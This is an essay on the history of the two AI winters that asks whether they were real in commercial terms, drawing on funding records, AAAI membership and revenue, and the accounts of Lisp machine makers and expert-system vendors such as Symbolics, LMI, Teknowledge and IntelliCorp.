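# Were the AI winters real in commercial terms?

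## The two AI winters and what a commercial test would measure

An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and reduced interest in it. Histories of the field usually count two, the first in the mid-1970s and the second from about 1987 into the 1990s. Each followed a boom in which researchers promised more than they delivered. Insiders' accounts mostly focus on government funding for laboratories, which leaves open whether companies kept buying and using AI after the grants and headlines had gone.

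### Two booms and two slumps

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth. Over the next two decades most of the field's money came from the US military, and most of that went to a few laboratories. Expectations were high. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over any human function in an organization.

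The first winter, usually dated 1974 to 1980, followed a critical British report by the mathematician James Lighthill and a shift by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, toward work with direct military uses. Very little AI was on sale at the time. The historian Thomas Haigh suggests in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the field depended so heavily on government sponsors largely because it had produced nothing with clear commercial potential. The AI business can therefore hardly have collapsed in the 1970s, whatever happened to the laboratories.

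The second boom did have products. An expert system is a program that applies rules gathered from human specialists to a narrow task, such as diagnosing blood infections. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote the rules, ran them on test cases, and went back with questions when the program got a case wrong. The best-known expert system was XCON, also called R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders for VAX computers into manufacturing configurations. Its first version had 480 rules, according to Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Many firms developed expert systems on Lisp machines, costly computers built to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research.

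Governments also started AI programs. Japan announced its Fifth Generation computer project, Britain and Europe started programs, and DARPA launched the Strategic Computing program in 1983. DARPA committed $1 billion to it over a planned ten years, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). At the end of 1987 the agency abandoned the program's flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in the same period.

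Historians disagree about when the second winter ended. An archived version of the encyclopedia article *AI winter* puts the end in 1993, while Haigh describes a slump of two decades. The end date affects any commercial test, because the software industry of 2005 had little in common with that of 1993.

AI later recovered its standing with different techniques. Machine learning refers to methods that let a program work out its behavior from data instead of following hand-written rules. One such method is the neural network, a set of simple connected units whose numerical weights change during training until the outputs fit the examples. Both ideas date from the 1950s. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals in an image-recognition contest, and a new rush of investment followed.

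### What the 1984 panel feared

The phrase "AI winter" is older than the second winter. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, a panel discussed whether the field was heading for a downturn. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), published in AI Magazine, is the transcript of that panel.

Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case set five years ahead. In it, Strategic Computing fails, Japan gives up on the Fifth Generation, every startup goes under, and big companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people already called this the "AI Winter", a term modeled on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He did not think the scenario likely,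 even in a milder form.

That scenario covered both business and research. The rest of the panel worried mostly about research and saw business as a possible threat to it. Roger Schank, who was also at Yale and had founded a company, called the press irrelevant and pointed instead to large corporations, which were filling their new AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups disappointed, Schank expected company presidents to complain to officials as senior as the Secretary of Defense, well above those who understood the work.

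Ron Ohlander of DARPA drew the line elsewhere. He expected a shakeout fairly soon among the makers of AI machines and the expert-system companies, but thought government funding would hold and probably grow. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts at all. Customers who got a helpful program, if a less helpful one than they had hoped for, would in his view become better informed and keep paying. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State guessed at an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble. (Marvin Minsky, whom some retellings credit with a warning at this session, was not on the panel.)

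At the height of the boom, an audience member asked for examples of expert systems in successful operation and could think of none besides R1. John McDermott, a leading builder of these systems, named several, including ACE and the Drilling Advisor, but did not know how regularly the companies used them or how much they saved.

The other exchange was with an employee of a Fortune 50 company, who described a four-person AI group that was replacing the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI". The employee expected steady demand for modest applications to even out the boom and bust. This was three years before the usual starting date of the second winter, so companies had reasons other than a crash to avoid the name "AI".

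### The standard and revisionist accounts

On the standard account, AI funding and AI business both collapsed after the field failed to deliver what it had promised. Haigh offers a convincing commercial explanation for the late-1980s collapse. Companies bought expert systems to save on scarce specialists, then found that they had to hire other scarce specialists to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal systems. Few companies could sustain that, especially once the shortage of AI people had driven up wages. The National Research Council notes that the programs were also brittle, so a small change in knowledge or working practice could make one obsolete.

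Haigh also compares expert systems with relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas of doubtful practicality, went through impressive prototypes, and reached the market through startups with close ties to universities. Unlike the expert-system vendors, Oracle and its competitors thrived. Both groups sold software to corporations at about the same time, which makes it harder to blame the expert-system vendors' troubles on the general state of the market.

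According to the revisionist account, one or both winters are exaggerated. Haigh takes this view of the 1970s, arguing that the research community grew steadily throughout. Nilsson (2013), in *Boomtimes*, goes further and applies the title's term to roughly the whole decade from 1975 to 1985, arguing that the promise of applications sustained overall funding from government and industry.

For the second winter, the strongest official support for the revisionist view comes from the US Department of Commerce. Its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) reported that AI vendors' revenues more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, in the middle of the supposed collapse. It estimated that 70–80% of Fortune 500 companies used AI to some degree. It also said that AI had partly "lost identity as a distinct product", because software makers increasingly built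 it into larger packages. The National Research Council made the same point five years later, describing the major commercial successes of AI research as "mostly hidden from view". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, quoted in *AI winter*, wrote in 2005 of many thousands of AI applications embedded in every industry. Phillips (1999) used an old joke to this effect, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, as the title of a thesis on the startups of the 1980s. If the revisionists are right, the winter was largely a counting error, because observers counted only the firms that called themselves AI companies.

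The Commerce figures need some care because one small program in one department would have counted as using AI "to varying degrees." The Commerce Department also called the vendors' market unprofitable and the available statistics on AI inadequate. *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector* (Charles, 1995) summarized the report at the time as a warning that the United States was losing ground through slow commercialization and falling federal funding.

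### Four quantities and one label

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "winter" for declines in at least four different quantities. Research money is what governments and companies spend on studying AI. Vendor revenue is what firms earn by selling AI hardware, software or services. Use is the number of AI systems in operation and the amount of work they do, regardless of price. Investment is what venture capitalists and shareholders put into AI firms.

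Investment, sales, software use and research funding need not move together. Investors pay for the growth they expect, so they may pull out of a company whose sales are still rising. If that company was selling below cost, it then fails, but its customers may keep using its software for years. Research funding can fall because a defense budget shrinks, with no change in what companies buy.

The gap between vendor revenue and use was wide. The Commerce Department put the North American market in 1993 at roughly $600 million, of which only a little over $200 million was vendors' sales and license fees. For neural networks and fuzzy logic (a control method that works with degrees of truth instead of a plain yes or no), the total was $150 million and vendors earned about $32 million, so a count based on their accounts would have missed almost four-fifths of the activity. Most of the remainder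 was systems that companies and government agencies developed for themselves, or components inside other software. In-house spending is imperfect evidence of use, since a company can spend heavily on a system that nobody ends up running.

The label "AI" also complicates measurement because it covered different techniques at different times. It was applied more broadly during the boom. Chandrasekaran complained in 1984 that AI had come to mean expert systems, then rules, then Lisp, until people thought they were doing AI whenever they wrote a Lisp program. Later it was applied more narrowly. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the encoded rules of expert systems returned in the 1990s as "business logic", and how neural network specialists preferred to call their work machine learning. Counting whatever was called AI therefore tends to overstate both the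 size of the boom and the depth of the bust.

Following the techniques avoids this but creates a different problem, because AI is usually a small part of the product that contains it. Chandrasekaran's own recipe for a useful system was 10% AI and 90% other things. The result therefore depends heavily on the attribution share, which is the fraction of a product's revenue credited to the AI inside it. Software that earns $50 million a year counts as $5 million of AI revenue at a share of 10%, and as $50 million if one counts the whole product. The Commerce Department credited AI research of the 1960s and 1970s with being directly responsible for spreadsheets and e-mail. With attribution that generous, probably no AI winter would show up in the figures.

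### What would make a winter "real"

Even when people measure the same quantity, they mean different things by a real winter. Suppose AI vendors sold $100 million of software last year, their sales have been growing by 50% a year, and they expect to sell $150 million this year.

- If they sell $80 million, there has been a fall in level, and the industry is smaller than it was.
- If they sell $110 million, growth has slowed from 50% to 10%, but the industry is larger than ever.
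- If they sell $140 million, growth is still a healthy 40% and results are nonetheless below expectations.

A firm that hired and borrowed in expectation of its share of the $150 million could go bankrupt in any of these cases, so we cannot tell from bankruptcies alone which one occurred. The standard account of a collapse is correct only if sales fell. The National Research Council judged that expert systems were as much a failure to meet expectations as a failure of technology, a weaker claim that is compatible with rising sales.

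Falling prices can also reduce vendors' revenue while customers use more of the product. Suppose customers run 100 expert systems on yearly licenses of $100,000 each, which brings vendors $10 million a year. Then versions for ordinary desktop computers halve the price, and customers run 30% more systems. Vendors now collect 130 × $50,000, or $6.5 million, which is 35% less than before. At half the price, use would have to double to restore the original revenue.

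The gap is even wider when customers buy systems outright. If they already own the 100 systems and buy only the additional 30, vendors take in $1.5 million that year. Price changes on this scale were plausible at the time. The Commerce Department estimated that most systems vendors sold in the early 1990s cost between about $100 and $250,000, so a shift toward cheaper systems could cut revenue without any loss of customers. Vendor revenue can also grow from consulting fees while the number of working systems falls, so the doubling of revenue from 1988 to 1993 does not establish whether use grew.

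The table lists what each account predicts for the second winter, the only one with a sizable AI industry to test. Both accounts predict that the term "AI" would go out of fashion, so a drop in press mentions can't be used to choose between them. Installed systems and products under other names are better tests because the predictions differ most there.

| Kind of evidence | Standard account | Revisionist account |
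|---|---|---|
| Research budgets | Deep, lasting cuts across the field | Cuts at some agencies and laboratories, with overall support holding up |
| Vendors' accounts | Falling revenue and widespread failures | Failures among sellers of costly products, with sales moving to cheaper ones |
| Investment in AI firms | Investors leave | Investors back similar techniques under other names |
| Installed systems | Customers abandon most of them and build few new ones | Most stay in service or give way to successors, and the total grows |
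| Products under other names | Small sales, or little AI inside | Sales large enough to offset the vendors' losses |
| Patents | Fewer after the late 1980s | Steady or rising numbers |
| Press coverage | Less about AI and its techniques alike | Less about "AI", more about the renamed techniques |

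## Research budgets, memberships and conferences

The evidence that AI research suffered during the winters is patchy, particularly for the 1970s. Historians have concentrated on a few famous laboratories, whose experience may not be typical of the field. Most people who argue that business escaped the winters nevertheless assume that research did not.

### The Lighthill report and Edinburgh

In 1971 Brian Flowers, the chairman of Britain's Science Research Council, approached James Lighthill, an outsider to the field, about a report on AI. In the abstract of the *Lighthill Report* (1972), Lighthill promised only to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months with its literature.

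Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, or machines for particular industrial or technical jobs. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between them, which included general-purpose robots and was supposed to unite the other two in a single science of machine intelligence. Lighthill supported A and C and opposed ambitious spending on B. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he reasoned that work on factory automation had brought tangible gains and that psychology and neurology had benefited from computers, but he was far more dismissive of "pure" AI.

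Some work in the favored categories had also gone badly. In automatic theorem proving, which Lighthill put in category A, the "combinatorial explosion" had cancelled out the benefit of better computers. If a program has ten choices at every step, each extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences by ten, so a machine ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead. In category B, Lighthill had high praise for SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for answering questions and obeying commands about a simulated table of toy blocks, but he cautioned against generalizing from one success.

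The Lighthill report was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in Lighthill's papers that the research council had given him a preliminary steer. Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, says more bluntly that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the leading British center for AI. Agar also traces the verdict to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Yet according to a study that Agar cites, Michie helped to launch a university-based company to sell compilers and other software for POP-2, a programming language from his own department. Agar wonders whether Lighthill was unaware of this or disregarded it.

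The council published the survey together with replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Michie objected at length, but Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill.

What happened at Edinburgh afterwards can be read in two ways. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill said the report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", because the university could reorganize the main work while Michie moved to the sidelines. Lighthill had an obvious interest in that version. The center had survived, but a month before the letter Needham, who had sided with Lighthill in 1973, had recommended a "significant upgrading" of its staff and facilities. He was then reviewing British AI research with the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer. Haigh thinks it is unclear whether the attack on one laboratory set off an international collapse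 in funding, or how it could have.

### DARPA changes its terms

American AI research funding had more to do with the Vietnam War than with the Lighthill report. In the 1960s DARPA, then called ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It funded well-connected groups without formal competitive review and did not ask them for specific results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT, sent it a great deal of money, and later returned to its faculty.

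Congress then barred the agency from paying for research without a direct military purpose. Haigh dates the law to 1973, although the best-known version, the Mansfield Amendment, passed in 1969. If the pressure began in 1969, Lighthill cannot have started it. The law applied to university research in general, and Congress passed it out of concern about military influence on campuses, so a laboratory could lose money however well its programs worked.

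Responsibility for basic research moved increasingly to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. DARPA's spending on AI alone therefore overstates the loss, since another sponsor could fund some of the work. The foundation may not have made up the whole difference, however, because it had made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s.

Speech recognition shows how much the record of funding cuts depends on which budgets are counted. DARPA's speech understanding program ran from 1971 to 1976, and the agency did not fund an immediate successor. Histories of the first winter often include this among the cuts. Over the same years IBM funded its own speech research, hoping to find a new market for its mainframes. Its group, under Fred Jelinek, gave up hand-written linguistic rules and used a large body of text to estimate which words were likely to follow others. By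 1984, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, the system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Because DARPA classed its speech program as AI and IBM did not class Jelinek's work that way, a total for "AI research" would show the end of DARPA's program but omit IBM's continuing work.

Individual researchers could move as well. Peter Hart worked on the robot project at SRI, a research institute in California, until the ARPA money ran out. He then became known for his work on expert systems, ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger, and co-founded a startup in 1983.

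The clearest collapse in American funding came earlier and in a different branch, machine translation. In 1966 a government panel known as ALPAC issued a damning report on the field, and federal support largely disappeared. The report came out during a period that most histories count as a golden age of AI.

### Haigh's membership figures

Haigh's main evidence against a first winter is the growth of SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the five worst years, it had 3,500. It had grown by about 23% a year, slightly faster than before Lighthill. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

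These numbers rule out a general loss of interest in AI. They are weaker evidence about research, because joining a special interest group costs little and requires no research. The SIGART Bulletin later divided the American field into a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Hobbyists and company programmers could have accounted for much of the membership growth while the large laboratories shrank.

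The comparison with the ACM may overstate AI's relative growth, because the society's membership had levelled off while computer science was expanding very quickly in the 1970s. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, reports that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. That is growth of about 20% a year, compared with about 21% for SIGART from 1969 to 1978. On this comparison AI roughly kept pace with a booming discipline, which is less impressive than outgrowing the ACM but still hard to reconcile with a winter.

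Other evidence also suggests growth. The field had begun with a workshop of about ten people, and its 1977 international conference had nearly 1,000 registrants. In 1979, members of the field founded a national society, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Haigh presents the membership data as only a first step, and suspects that student enrollments, publications and conference attendance would also show steady growth.

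None of this measures funding, so it does not contradict the laboratory heads who remembered cuts. The podcast network TWiT's summary of a later interview with Haigh describes a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon while the wider field grew. The frost may not have affected all three equally, since Haigh wrote in his own column that Carnegie Mellon was winning substantial ARPA funding by the 1970s. Some laboratories probably did lose funding in the first winter, above all Edinburgh and those that had relied on ARPA's informal grants. People from the elite laboratories were also the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs, which would explain why their experience became the accepted history of the field.

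### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

The second winter is better documented, and Haigh accepts that it happened. In the United States it began with Strategic Computing, a DARPA program that had promised too much. DARPA justified the program to Congress by its direct military applications. The plan assumed that expert systems, language understanding and computer vision already worked well enough for large-scale use, and that faster hardware was the main thing missing.

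The $1 billion planned over ten years for DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which histories usually quote, is a poor measure of spending on AI. The program also paid for microelectronics and massively parallel supercomputers, so only part of the money was meant for AI. Using the full amount exaggerates both the boom and the bust that followed as the program faded.

Speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed. Haigh adds that budget cuts under President Reagan contributed to the retreat. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle, but later self-driving vehicles built on the work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab. DARPA-backed planning research also continued and led to DART, a system for scheduling military transport.

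In their 2002 history of the program, which Haigh quotes, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman say DARPA's leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and redirect computer research toward high-performance computing. They write, "Numerical processing replaced logical processing as the defining goal." A university computer science department might hardly have noticed this shift in funding, but the AI group inside it lost its main sponsor.

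Japan's Fifth Generation project ended less abruptly than it did in Drew McDermott's worst-case scenario. Its machines found little commercial use, but it began in 1982 as a ten-year program and ran until 1992, so it is weak evidence of a sudden collapse in funding.

The Japanese project may have had a larger effect on other countries' budgets. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three AI companies, campaigned successfully to present it as a major economic threat and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". The American, British and European governments then granted money out of fear of Japan, and that money could easily be cut once the fear passed, whatever the state of the technology.

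In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump was not worldwide. Haigh warns that English-language histories treat AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project, so there may be other exceptions.

Universities also changed more slowly than sponsors did. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses vanished or that established professors left the subject in large numbers. The model curriculum that the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society issued in 1991, well into the second winter, made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas for every computer science student, though it gave them only nine lecture hours. The damage was to grants, and through them to openings for graduate students and postdocs, so a count of professors would miss most of it.

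### What AAAI lost

AAAI's records are useful for studying the second winter because the association served both researchers and companies. Buchanan (2005) recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that the expert-systems boom raised attendance at AAAI's national conference and brought in substantial income from trade shows and magazine advertising. Buchanan, who was secretary-treasurer from 1986 to 1992, had the money invested in stocks and bonds.

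Attendance at AAAI's conference held up for longer than the usual dates for the AI winter suggest. The 1986 conference in Philadelphia drew 5,400 paying attendees, according to a conference report by Jeffrey Stone. The Seattle meeting a year later drew just under 5,100, and Stone blames the dip mainly on competition from the international AI conference in Milan. In 1988 AAAI counted 5,588, the highest of the three years, along with 96 vendors and 1,731 exhibitor staff. Haigh finds that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and then dropped sharply. That figure covers more than one conference, so it is compatible with AAAI's own attendance holding up through the summer of 1988.

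Most of the people at that meeting were not academics. Deans, professors and teachers made up 8% of attendees, research scientists 14%, engineers and managers about 13% each, and programmers and analysts 10.5%. Some of the research scientists presumably worked for companies. Many people left the question blank, so all these shares may be too low. A later fall in attendance at such a conference could therefore be due largely to declining business interest, even though it looks like an academic statistic.

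The accounts separate the two groups more clearly. The table compares AAAI's revenue in 1989 (AAAI, 1990) and 1992 (AAAI, 1993).

| Source of revenue | 1989 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference tutorials | $671,549 | $245,746 | −63% |
| *AI Magazine* | $187,729 | $73,415 | −61% |
| Conference exhibits | $515,600 | $273,000 | −47% |
| Conference technical program | $714,624 | $464,521 | −35% |
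| Membership dues | $470,651 | $446,031 | −5% |

The exhibits, where companies paid to show their products, lost almost half their revenue in three years, while dues barely changed. According to minutes from March 1993, exhibit revenue had "plummeted" because industry had turned to other areas, and magazine advertising had suffered too.

The 1989 conference was held jointly with the international AI conference, which probably drew a larger crowd and inflated that year's conference figures. AAAI held the 1987 meeting on its own, so that year is a fairer match for 1992. Exhibits earned a surplus of $380,086 in 1987 and $11,093 in 1992, so the fall does not depend on the choice of year. AAAI may have charged more of its costs to the exhibits by 1992, which would make the surplus fall more steeply than sales. Dues income may also understate the loss of members, because the price of a regular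 membership rose from $25 in 1987 to $40 in 1992. The minutes confirm that membership, which was about 13,000 in 1990, had been declining for two years.

The large difference between exhibits and dues suggests that the second winter hurt business interest in AI more than it hurt the research community. But dues are better evidence about the number of researchers than about their funding. A professor whose grant had ended could easily keep paying $40 a year, so dues could have stayed steady despite deep cuts in research funding. The size of those cuts remains uncertain without annual figures for AI grants across several agencies.

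AAAI was in no financial danger. Its reserves grew from $4.4 million at the end of 1987 to $7.0 million at the end of 1992. By then it depended on investment income, without which it would have lost about $230,000 in 1992, slightly more than the $201,517 it spent that year on grants and scholarships. Profits from the boom in effect paid for student travel and workshops during the slump. The mood was nevertheless poor. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) remembers continuing concern about a "winter" in 1993–95 and an effort to agree on a path for AI, with realistic predictions about the following decade.

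### After the trough

Haigh puts the low point of conference attendance at around 1999. According to minutes in AAAI's *News* (2000), membership was "fairly steady" apart from slight erosion each year. The national conference received 432 submissions and accepted 143. Submissions to AAAI's separate conference on deployed applications dropped significantly in 1993 but increased substantially in 2000.

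By this time attendance at AAAI's national conference had become a poor guide to the size of the field. The conference on data mining, the search for useful patterns in large databases, had previously met at the same time as the national conference. In 1997 it met separately, on the other side of the country and just after a gathering of statisticians. AAAI (1997) reported that attendance at the data mining conference was increasing and that companies in finance, marketing and health care were using the techniques. Anyone who went only to that conference would no longer have been counted in the national conference's attendance, despite doing much the same work as before.

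Neural network researchers started their own conference in 1987, as the second winter was beginning. By the 2010s it was much larger than AAAI's. Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011 and invited machine learning specialists onto its program committee, but few were interested.

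## Accounts of the companies that sold AI

The exhibitors that AAAI lost around 1990 belonged to an industry that had barely existed in the mid-1970s.

### Sales before 1980

Optical character recognition, which researchers count as AI, had been on the market since the 1950s. It turns printed text into computer data, and by the 1970s postal services and large companies used it to sort mail and enter paper records. Its makers sold it as data-processing equipment to customers who wanted to save on typing. Neither the Lighthill report nor a change in DARPA policy gave them a reason to stop buying.

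The Artificial Intelligence Corporation, or AICorp, is the oldest company Phillips profiles among those that marketed themselves as AI companies. A former Dartmouth professor founded it in 1975. Its program, Intellect, let people question a company database in ordinary English. Intellect reached the market only in 1980, so AICorp spent the first winter developing it and had no sales to lose. By 1984 AICorp had sold more than 200 copies at around $50,000 each, or about $10 million in total. The other relevant vendors were founded later: Inference in 1979, IntelliCorp and the two main makers of Lisp machines in 1980, and Teknowledge in 1981.

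The first slump may even have helped start the industry. According to Phillips, American researchers turned to companies to continue their work after DARPA money became harder to get.

### Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc.

The two main Lisp machine makers, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), came out of MIT's AI laboratory and began by selling a computer that the laboratory had designed for its own programmers. Richard Greenblatt wanted LMI to grow without outside investors. Weinreb, in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, called this "totally unrealistic" for a hardware manufacturer, though Weinreb worked for Symbolics.

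LMI had sold only 23 machines by the end of 1983. Its sales reached $10 million in 1984, and by late 1985 it had taken about $40 million from investors. A 1986 trade estimate put LMI's share of the $200 million market for Lisp machines at 13%, which would be about $26 million, but the company had not made a profit since 1980. It filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. LMI's failure seems to have hurt Texas Instruments, which had bought a quarter of LMI in 1983 and also made Lisp machines. Texas Instruments' industrial automation and AI business lost money in 1987, partly because a major customer had gone bankrupt. Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately* presumed that the customer was LMI.

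Symbolics was several times larger. *Symbolics, Inc.*, a 1998 MIT student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, gives the company's revenue for the three years in which its business went from growth to decline.

| Fiscal year | Products ($ million) | Services ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

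Product sales fell by 45% in two years. Service revenue doubled over the same period as training and consulting grew, which suggests that many owners were still using their machines, or at least trying to learn how. But the extra $13 million from services replaced less than a third of the $46 million lost in hardware sales.

Symbolics lost more than $25 million in fiscal 1987, according to an IEEE article that Horton (1988) reposted in an online discussion of the company's stock. By the spring of 1988 it had reported six losing quarters in a row. It had employed more than 1,000 people at its height, but only about 730 when Tech Monitor reported a further cut of about 10%. A new chief executive, who took over in 1988, reduced the number to 450. Symbolics also struggled to sublet offices in Massachusetts and Los Angeles, where it had signed ten-year leases in 1986 because it expected more growth.

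Symbolics returned to profit for a time but sought bankruptcy protection in January 1993. According to its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (Symbolics, 1996), a finance company bought nearly all of Symbolics' assets in 1995 for about $535,000, roughly half a percent of its 1986 revenue. Shareholders got nothing, and neither did the general unsecured creditors, who had claimed more than $11 million.

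### How Lisp machines lost their market

Customers originally had good reasons to pay $100,000 for a Lisp machine. Lisp programs store nearly everything as lists that grow and shrink while the program runs, which takes a lot of memory and a lot of computation to manage it. The standard laboratory computer of the 1970s, DEC's PDP-10, could address only about 262,000 memory locations in the usual form of Lisp, and many users had to share the machine. Compiled Lisp code also took up more space on the PDP-10. A short program for computing factorials took 576 bits there and 160 bits on MIT's Lisp machine.

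Ordinary computers then improved. A company such as Sun sold its workstations to all kinds of engineers, so it could spread the cost of each new design over far more customers than Symbolics could. Graylin and colleagues find that by the mid-1980s a Sun could run Lisp well enough for development work. In 1988 the cheapest Sun cost $14,000, while a machine in Symbolics' main product line cost between $36,000 and $125,000. The Symbolics machine was still better, and programmers who knew it well were fiercely loyal to it, but few companies needed its advantages.

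To compete with Symbolics, the workstations also needed a good version of Lisp. In 1983 Symbolics laid off a group of programmers working on Lisp for ordinary hardware. They founded Lucid, and IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Sun all eventually sold Lucid's Lisp with their machines.

The third change was in the expert-system tools, the packages customers used to build their own systems. Most were written in Lisp, which corporate computing departments disliked because Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive, and because someone had to write software to connect the expert system to the company's databases. At the end of 1985 Teknowledge announced that it would drop Lisp for C, a language that ran on almost any computer. Inference's tool, ART, came out in 1985 on Lisp machines from Symbolics and Texas Instruments. A year later it also ran on workstations from Sun and DEC, according to INPUT's *Addendum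 on Market Perception of Inference Corp* (1989), and by 1989 it was available for PCs and IBM mainframes. IntelliCorp stayed with Lisp for longer, but Tech Monitor reported that from early 1988 customers would be able to build an application with its tool, KEE, on an expensive machine and run the finished version on cheaper, ordinary PCs with Intel's 386 chip.

Makers of Lisp machines responded by cutting prices. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. In March 1988 Texas Instruments put its Lisp chip on a board inside an Apple Macintosh and sold the combination for $15,000 to $25,000. It was about two and a half times as fast as the $40,000 machine the company had introduced in 1984, so a customer got at least four times as much computing for each dollar. At these prices the manufacturers needed several times as many buyers, but there were too few. About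 7,000 Lisp machines were installed worldwide by 1988, and Harvey Newquist, who edited the newsletter *AI Trends*, suspected that there were fewer experienced Lisp programmers than machines. Xerox closed its Lisp machine spin-off in 1989, and Texas Instruments discontinued its line in 1991.

Lisp machine makers could lose customers who had not given up on AI. Suppose a team of ten programmers replaces ten Lisp machines at $100,000 each with ten workstations at $14,000 each. Hardware spending drops from $1 million to $140,000, and the Lisp machine maker loses the account. The team may still be working on the same project, with a new version of the same tool.

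Many customers seem to have moved in this way. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an issue of a newsletter for expert-system managers, estimated that Lisp workstations made up only 20% of the hardware used for expert systems, and that most of those dated from before 1989. The rest was largely PCs, Unix workstations, DEC computers and IBM mainframes. Sun attributed about 5% of its revenue to the AI market. Its annual sales had passed $1 billion by then, so this implies at least $50 million a year, close to Symbolics' product sales in 1988. As a seller, Sun probably defined the AI market generously, but the money had clearly not all disappeared, and much of it had gone to companies that were not thought of as AI companies.

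Applied Expert Systems, known as Apex, would have been in trouble whatever the state of AI. It sold a financial-planning program that ran only on Xerox's Lisp machines, at a time when most planners did not use a computer at all. Apex was bringing in $8–9 million a year, mainly from the insurer Travelers. Then a change in the tax law made part of the program's purpose obsolete, Travelers pulled out, and revenue fell to $2 million "in a day", as Phillips puts it.

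### The expert-system vendors

The trade press called Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group the "Gang of Four". Jeffcoate (1988), an analyst at the consultancy Ovum, described 1987–88 as a "terrible period" in which all four had made losses and cut staff. Their accounts show that the four fared rather differently.

Teknowledge came closest to a collapse. It expected a loss of roughly $2.9 million on sales of about $20.5 million for the year to June 1987, according to Tech Monitor. In 1988 it lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million. In one quarter its sales fell 31% to $3.8 million, and it dismissed 60 of its 200 employees. Tech Monitor reported that it was also closing its direct sales operation. Teknowledge blamed heavy spending on development and marketing, along with falling prices for its tools. It had introduced its PC tool at about $12,000, and by 1988 a small company,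 Paperback Software, was selling one for $99. Teknowledge soon merged with a robot maker, American Cimflex, and did not return to profit until 1994.

IntelliCorp's sales held up much better. It started in genetics software, with revenue of little more than $100,000 in 1982, according to the company history *IntelliCorp Inc*. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), co-founder Peter Friedland put revenue at just over $2 million in 1984, about $9 million in 1985, and about $20 million at its peak a couple of years later. Phillips reports $22 million for 1989, with a profit of almost $1 million. IntelliCorp's sales therefore fell little in the worst years, although it lost money. Friedland dates its real downturn to about 1992. By then the company had shifted its attention from KEE to a newer product and confused its customers, and a $34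 million sale of the whole business had fallen through. It survived on a small scale and filed its annual report (IntelliCorp 1997) on the form then reserved for companies with revenue under $25 million.

Inference did not publish its revenue. In April 1989 it had 85 employees and had licensed ART to about 300 firms. From 1988 to 1990 its consultants brought in most of the revenue and all of the profit, so it had in effect become a services company. In 1995 the part of Inference that made software for call centers went public.

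Carnegie Group had not made a profit by 1989, but under new managers it then had eight profitable quarters in a row, and by 1992 it employed 175 people. That year it lost its defense business, which had provided 40% of its revenue, and laid off a fifth of its staff.
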